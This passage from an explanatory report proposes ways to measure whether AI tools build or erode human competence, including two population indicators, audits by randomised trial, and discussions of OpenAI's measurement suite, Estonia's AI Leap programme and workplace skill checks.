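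The objection is strongest for assisted performance, which a better model can raise even if people do nothing differently. Learning also depends on which parts of the work people still do themselves, and a new model may not change that. The Turkish trial suggested, though not conclusively, that even a chatbot that made no mistakes would have lowered exam scores. A newer model might explain things better or make it more tempting to hand over the whole task, so it could teach better or worse than the last one.

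The Medly researchers distinguish a tool's technology from its teaching features, such as hints and adaptive practice, and from the aim behind them, such as getting pupils to recall what they know. The technology may change every few months, but the aim can stay the same for years. They recommend recording which version pupils used and how teachers used it, then repeating the trial as the product changes.

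The college could hold a new lottery with each intake of learners. The tests would stay comparable and the control group would still work without AI, but the people offered AI would get the current version. If the retained gain were 2 points in the first year, 2 in the second and 7 in the third, the college would have reason to think that something in the newer version had helped. With one trial, it would know only about a model it no longer used. Its results would always be at least three months behind, because it would have to wait that long to test what people remembered.

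Trials that compare ways of using AI may stay useful for longer than trials that compare products. Sims, Anders and colleagues, in *Experimental education research*, argue that small effects, wide margins of error and varying results have limited the practical use of trials meant to show which programme is the best value. A college that learns Maple beats Birch will need to check again after the next update. If it learns that people remember more when they attempt an entry before asking for help, it can try this with any assistant it buys.

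## How could a country, school system or employer track competence as AI spreads?

A trial like the college's covers one group of learners and one assistant. To know whether a whole population is becoming more capable, a government needs figures it can publish every year, as it can for AI adoption. No established statistic measures this. We propose the two indicators below, adapted from learning poverty and learning-adjusted years of schooling (LAYS). The unaided shortfall counts people who can't do a task without AI, and learning-adjusted use weights the number of AI users by how much they learn.

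### The unaided shortfall

**Unaided shortfall = people who cannot do a defined task without AI ÷ everyone in the population**

A statistics office might test whether people can read a one-page letter from a bank and work out how much to pay and by when. The measure would include both people who use AI every day and people who never use it, just as learning poverty includes children in and out of school. Learning poverty counts every child out of school as unable to read, but the office couldn't assume that people who don't use AI can't read a bank letter, so it would have to test both groups.

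The table follows a hypothetical group of 100 adults.

| | Start | 40 more people use AI and nobody's skill changes | AI use stays the same and 5 users lose the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using AI | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Users who can do the task without AI | 30 (75%) | 46 (58%) | 25 (63%) |
| Everyone who can do the task without AI | 54 | 54 | 49 |
| Unaided shortfall | 46% | 46% | 51% |

When AI use doubles, the share of users who can do the task drops from 75 to 58 percent because the new users were already less skilled. A newspaper could report this as evidence that AI is making people less capable, although nobody's skill has changed. The shortfall stays at 46 percent and rises only when five people lose the skill, a change the adoption figure would miss.

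With a random sample of 2,000 adults, the margin of error on the shortfall would be about 2 percentage points. The margin on a change between two such surveys would be about 3 points, so a shortfall growing by 1 point a year would take several years to show up clearly.

Like PISA scores, the shortfall can't show why skills have changed. A country's shortfall might shrink because its schools have improved, even while AI is holding people back.

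### Learning-adjusted use

**Learning-adjusted use = share of people using AI × (retained gain per user ÷ benchmark gain)**

We suggest a benchmark of 0.20 standard deviations (SD), the level above which Kraft counts an education programme's effect as large. A country would score 100 percent if everybody used AI and learned 0.20 SD more than they would have without it. The table compares two invented countries and shows one of them, Norland, again two years later.

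| | Norland | Westmark | Norland, two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share using AI | 60% | 30% | 80% |
| Retained gain per user | +0.02 SD | +0.20 SD | −0.05 SD |
| Gain as a share of the benchmark | 0.1 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Learning-adjusted use | 6% | 30% | −20% |

Norland has twice Westmark's adoption rate but a fifth of its learning-adjusted use. Two years later, Norland's adoption has risen by a third, but its users are learning less than they would have without AI. Its learning-adjusted use is therefore negative, and each extra user lowers it further.

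LAYS can't go below zero, and zero on its test scale has no particular meaning, whereas a retained gain of zero means AI made no difference. The benchmark only sets the units, so choosing 0.10 SD would double every score in the table and leave the ranking unchanged.

One weakness of the index is that it treats 100 people who each gain a little the same as 10 people who each gain ten times as much. An average gain of zero could also hide large gains for strong learners and large losses for weak ones, so a ministry should publish the gain for each group separately.

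"Use" also has to mean the same thing in both parts of the formula. Suppose 60 percent of pupils have opened a chatbot at least once, 20 percent use an AI tutor every week, and a trial finds that weekly use of the tutor produces a gain of 0.16 SD. The correct index for the tutor is 16 percent, but using the 60 percent figure would give 48 percent.

### Why the count needs an audit

A survey can estimate how many people use AI, but selection bias keeps it from measuring how much they gain. In PISA 2025, pupils who used chatbots for schoolwork scored about 20 points lower in science on average, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of an OpenAI report on education. That is roughly 0.2 SD. Schleicher, who runs PISA, says the gap doesn't show cause and effect. If a ministry treated it as the retained gain anyway, a country where 60 percent of pupils used chatbots would score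 −60 percent.

Even a more detailed survey wouldn't show whether AI use caused a difference in scores. Hindustan Times' *What AI is doing to how children learn* (2026) reports that scores were lower where chatbots wrote pupils' essays, unless lessons had taught pupils to check the output. But schools that teach checking may be better in other ways too. Such differences between groups can also make AI look more helpful than it is. If Norland's users would have scored 0.3 SD higher than non-users even without AI, a simple comparison would put its learning-adjusted use at 96 percent instead of 6 percent.

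We therefore suggest pairing the broad count with a small randomised trial like the college's, including an unaided test months later. The trial should recruit from the same population as the survey, since a gain among university volunteers is weak evidence of a gain among pensioners.

In an audit of 800 people in each country, with a good baseline test and full take-up, the margin of error on the retained gain would be about 0.1 SD either way. Norland's index would then be 6 percent, give or take 30 points, and Westmark's would be 30 percent, give or take 15, so nobody could tell which country was ahead. With about 3,100 people in each country, the margins would halve, and we could conclude that Westmark was probably ahead. Audits with low take-up would need to be larger still.

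The audit measures the gain only for people who use AI because of the lottery. People who took it up on their own years ago may gain more or less, and their earlier adoption can't be randomised. The index therefore relies on the assumption that the two groups are similar.

### OpenAI's measurement suite

In March 2026 OpenAI announced its Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, a set of tools for tracking how students learn with ChatGPT over time. Much of it works on students' conversations, after OpenAI has removed identifying details. It has four main parts for measurement:

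- **Classifiers** pick out "learning moments" in the conversations and label features of them, such as whether the student corrected an error.
- **Quality graders** score each moment on whether the student achieved their aim and whether ChatGPT taught well.
- **Longitudinal graders** follow the same student over time and track persistence, engagement and how well the student plans and checks their own work.
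- **Standard tests**, written by outside organisations, measure abilities such as memory, critical thinking and creativity. Students take them in ChatGPT before, during and after they have access to it.

Schools can add exam results, attendance or classroom observations.

Suppose a student is learning to solve equations. A classifier might find the moment she notices she has dropped a minus sign, and a grader might give ChatGPT credit for asking her to check the line instead of correcting the mistake. Three months later, the longitudinal graders might show that she now works longer before asking for help. Most trials record only a score before and after, so they would miss all of this.

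But a student's conversations show what she does with AI available, and a control group without ChatGPT has no conversations to grade. Only the tests and exams can measure how much of a gain students retain. Supervision matters because a student taking a test at home can open another chatbot in the next window, as students on the ALEKS maths platform probably did.

Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* raises a different objection, expressing distrust of a company that invents a measure to show that its product works. After OpenAI's trial of study mode produced mixed exam results, the company argued that existing ways of measuring learning were too narrow and introduced its own.

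In OpenAI's defence, it developed the suite with Estonia's University of Tartu and Stanford University's SCALE Initiative, uses tests that others wrote, and plans to release the suite publicly. It is also fairly open about the state of the evidence, which its *A consequential moment for AI and education* describes as "early and mixed". Its complaint about existing research is largely correct, since few trials follow learners for more than a few weeks.

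These are good reasons not to dismiss the suite, but they don't make it independent. Tartu researchers also helped to build the AI app that Estonian pupils use, and Tartu is running the trial of it. OpenAI plans to use the suite to improve its models. If it adjusts ChatGPT until the graders give it higher marks, the marks will rise whether or not students learn more. Tartu and Stanford could best guard against these problems by naming a supervised exam as the main outcome before seeing any results, and by publishing those results whatever they are. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* reported in March that OpenAI had no long-term results to publish yet.

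### Estonia's AI Leap

The largest test of the suite is in Estonia, whose government launched a national programme called AI Leap (TI-Hüpe) in 2025. Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that between 64 and 90 percent of students were already using commercial AI tools for schoolwork. The programme gives upper secondary pupils a version of ChatGPT that steers them towards working out an answer. If a pupil asks for an essay about Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for. The programme's staff check the app against 19 criteria from educational psychologists, such as whether it prompts pupils to find their own mistakes.

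The first year cost €4 million, split equally between the state and private partners, and covered 154 schools and about 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11. Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025), from the European Union's network on national education systems, gives September 2025 as the start date for pupils. But they didn't get the app until late January 2026, because schools had no legal basis for using AI apps in lessons until parliament changed the law in December.

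Slides by Ivo Visak, who runs AI Leap, show that usage was well short of the programme's targets by May (Visak, 2026, *TI-hüpe programm 2025/26*).

| Pupils, May 2026 | Number | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Invited to open an account | 19,674 | 100% |
| Opened an account | 12,417 | 63% |
| Used the app that month | 5,705 | 29% |

AI Leap had aimed for 80 percent of pupils to open accounts and 60 percent of account holders to use the app each month, but only 46 percent of account holders did. Someone could truthfully say that the programme gave 20,000 pupils an AI tutor or that fewer than 6,000 were using it.

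In a survey, 182 pupils gave the app an average rating of 3.07 out of 5, against a target of 4.2. The main complaints were that it asked too many questions and that ordinary ChatGPT was better. Pupils can misjudge what they have learned, as they did in the Turkish maths trial, so the low rating isn't evidence that the app teaches badly.

AI Leap planned from the start to measure more than this. Visak (2025) planned to judge the short-term effect by usage patterns and feedback, and the long-term effect through evaluations by Estonian universities. The University of Tartu, Stanford and OpenAI are now running a randomised trial that combines pupils' chat logs with standard tests and tracks motivation, persistence and study habits. OpenAI mentioned nearly 20,000 students, while Visak's slides list more than 9,000 in the study.

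The trial's value depends heavily on what its control group does. Estonia offered the app nationwide from the start, and most pupils were already using commercial chatbots. If the control group keeps using those, the trial can show whether the app is better than ordinary ChatGPT, which a school choosing between the two needs to know. But the trial would not detect whether both groups were learning less than they would with no AI.

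By late 2026 there were no results on learning. Apolitical expected findings before the end of the year, while Visak's slides schedule interim results for the 2026/27 school year and the full impact study for 2027/28. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* notes that OpenAI's November report, which draws on Estonia's experience, contains no learning results. OpenAI sells the product, but its report gives good advice: account activations, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and governments should require independent evaluations that suppliers can't refuse.

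Meanwhile, AI Leap plans to add 38,000 pupils in 2026/27, from vocational schools and the new grade 10, and to offer tools and training to up to 15,000 teachers of younger pupils. Those younger pupils don't get the app yet, according to *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) in Õpetajate Leht, Estonia's teachers' newspaper. Laura Kalda, AI Leap's chief operations officer, told an Irish parliamentary committee that the programme was waiting for an impact study before approaching primary pupils, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*.

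Estonia is waiting for evidence before giving the app to younger children, but it isn't waiting before giving it to tens of thousands more teenagers. That may be reasonable, since the teenagers would otherwise use commercial chatbots. But the expansion could also have produced more evidence. Visak told Õpetajate Leht that he knew of no vocational school that didn't want to join, so a lottery could have decided which of these schools started in 2026 and which in 2027. The schools still waiting would have been a control group as keen as the others.

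### Supervision, cost and privacy

Both indicators depend on tests that people take without AI, so someone has to supervise the tests in person. Software that claims to detect AI writing is a poor substitute. The Estonian Human Development Report's *Smart use of artificial intelligence requires human intelligence* (2026) argues that such software can't avoid false positives. A detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of honest work would flag 200 pupils in a national test taken by 20,000 honest pupils.

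Supervised tests need only cover a sample of people, which would cost less than testing everybody. Schools can supervise pupils, and interviewers can test adults at home, as volunteers for India's ASER survey do with children. Interviewers would also need to visit people who are hard to reach, because people who refuse a test may be weaker at the task.

As a rough illustration, suppose a home visit costs €60 and a supervised test at school costs €25. Measuring the shortfall among 2,000 adults would cost €120,000. Auditing 3,100 pupils with three tests each (before the programme, straight after it and later) would cost about €232,000. Together, these would cost about 9 percent of AI Leap's first-year budget. A country of 100 million people would need samples of about the same size as Estonia's, so larger countries would pay much less per person. Small countries could share the cost by using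 the same tests.

A government could save money by relying on its supplier's measurements, but that might cost more later. AI Leap commissioned the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics to assess its risks, and AI Leap's summary of the assessment warns that a supplier could raise its prices. If the only record of pupils' progress came from tools inside ChatGPT, switching to a cheaper app would interrupt that record.

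The ethics centre also lists unauthorised access to pupils' data among its 12 risks. Chat logs are particularly sensitive. AI Leap's app checks for warning signs and directs pupils to support services, so its designers expect some pupils to confide in it. Removing names may not make the logs anonymous, since a pupil may describe her family or village.

A statistics office could calculate our two indicators without the logs, using each person's test score, whether they use AI and, in the audit, their lottery group. Researchers who want to know how pupils used AI could ask a smaller group for permission to study their conversations. Publishing no figures for groups of fewer than, say, ten people would keep a village school's results from identifying a child.

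### Tests that go out of date

A test can become useless once people have seen its questions, and pupils can now use a chatbot to generate many practice versions of any question that leaks. Testers can keep most questions secret and replace some each time, including any that have leaked. Results on the repeated questions then show whether people's competence has changed.

A task can also become outdated. Reading a bank letter may be a poor test in 2035 if banks no longer send letters. When a statistics office changes the task, it should give half its sample the old version and half the new one in the same year. If the shortfall is 46 percent on the old task and 50 percent on the new one, the change of task accounts for 4 percentage points. Without this overlap, people could mistake the change for a loss of skill, just as they could mistake the US Census Bureau's new wording for a surge in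 AI use.

Governments should drop a task that AI does well from their assessments only if people no longer need the skill themselves, whether to learn something harder or to check the AI. They should make the decision public, because dropping a task on which people are getting worse would make the national figures look better.

### When money follows the indicator

Kenya's school registers became less reliable once grants depended on them. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more people use any social indicator to make decisions, the more open it becomes to corruption. Tests are better evidence than registers, but people can distort them too.

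A school that wanted a lower shortfall could drill pupils on the one task in the survey or keep its weakest pupils at home on the day of the survey. A ministry could quietly lower the pass mark. Learning-adjusted use can be distorted less obviously, because the retained gain is a difference between two groups and goes up when the control group does worse. A company paid for a large gain would benefit if the control group had dull lessons and no extra help, even if its product taught nothing new.

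Rewards should not go to the people who supply the figures. A statistics office or an exam board with no stake in the result could choose the sample, supervise the tests and decide what the control group gets. It should also register each audit in advance.

Testing only a sample of pupils offers some protection against cheating. If a survey tests 2,000 pupils from 200 schools, it has only ten from each, far too few to rank schools or pay them by results. A head teacher who can't gain from a better score has little reason to cheat. Keeping the national figure reliable is worth giving up the league table that some officials want.

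Some incentives are useful, however. A government could pay an AI supplier partly for the gains pupils retain, as measured by an independent audit, instead of for the number of accounts. The supplier would then have a reason to care whether pupils learn. This would work only if the supplier had no influence over the test and the audit were large enough that payments didn't depend mostly on luck.

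### An employer with 300 staff

A firm has less need for a national-style index, but it can still count shortfalls. It should first list the few tasks that staff must be able to do without AI, either because they check the AI's work or because the work must go on when the AI fails. In an accounting firm, one such task might be reconciling a month's accounts. The list should leave out tasks the firm has deliberately handed over to AI.

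Suppose 40 of the firm's 300 staff reconcile accounts. Before the firm introduces the AI assistant, all 40 do a supervised exercise without it and 8 fail. A year later, they do another of equal difficulty, again without the assistant, and 14 fail. Seven people who passed the first time now fail, and one who failed now passes. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about 7 times in 100. The result would justify some retraining, though it isn't proof and a new accounting system could also be the cause.

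The firm can't reliably estimate a retained gain by itself. If a lottery gave the assistant to 20 of the 40 and all 20 used it, the margin of error would be about 0.44 SD either way, nearly as large as the whole gain that senior patent lawyers made in Google's trial. A trade association could instead run one trial across many accounting firms, as Google did with law firms. If every firm used the same exercises, each could also compare its own shortfall with the average.

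New recruits have no earlier score, but the firm can give each year's trainees the same kind of exercise after 12 months in the job and compare their scores with those of trainees who joined before the assistant was introduced. The firm has to start before everyone has trained with AI, because after that it can't collect the comparison scores.

Employers can also learn by planning interruptions like the accidental ones in the customer-support study. A firm could switch off its assistant for one randomly chosen morning every three months and see which work slows down and which errors appear. It should avoid doing this where a mistake would reach a client before anyone checked it.

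Two one-hour exercises a year for all 300 staff would take only 600 hours, about a third of one person's working year. If half the staff use AI and each saves just under 2 hours a week, as the American survey figures suggest, the firm would recover that time in a little over two weeks.

Staff may cram, get help or stay at home if they suspect that the firm will use the results to decide whom to dismiss. An outside assessor could run the exercises, give each person their own result and report only totals to managers. The firm should also decide in advance what it will do if the shortfall rises. For example, trainees might spend one week a month reconciling accounts by hand, then use the assistant to check their work.
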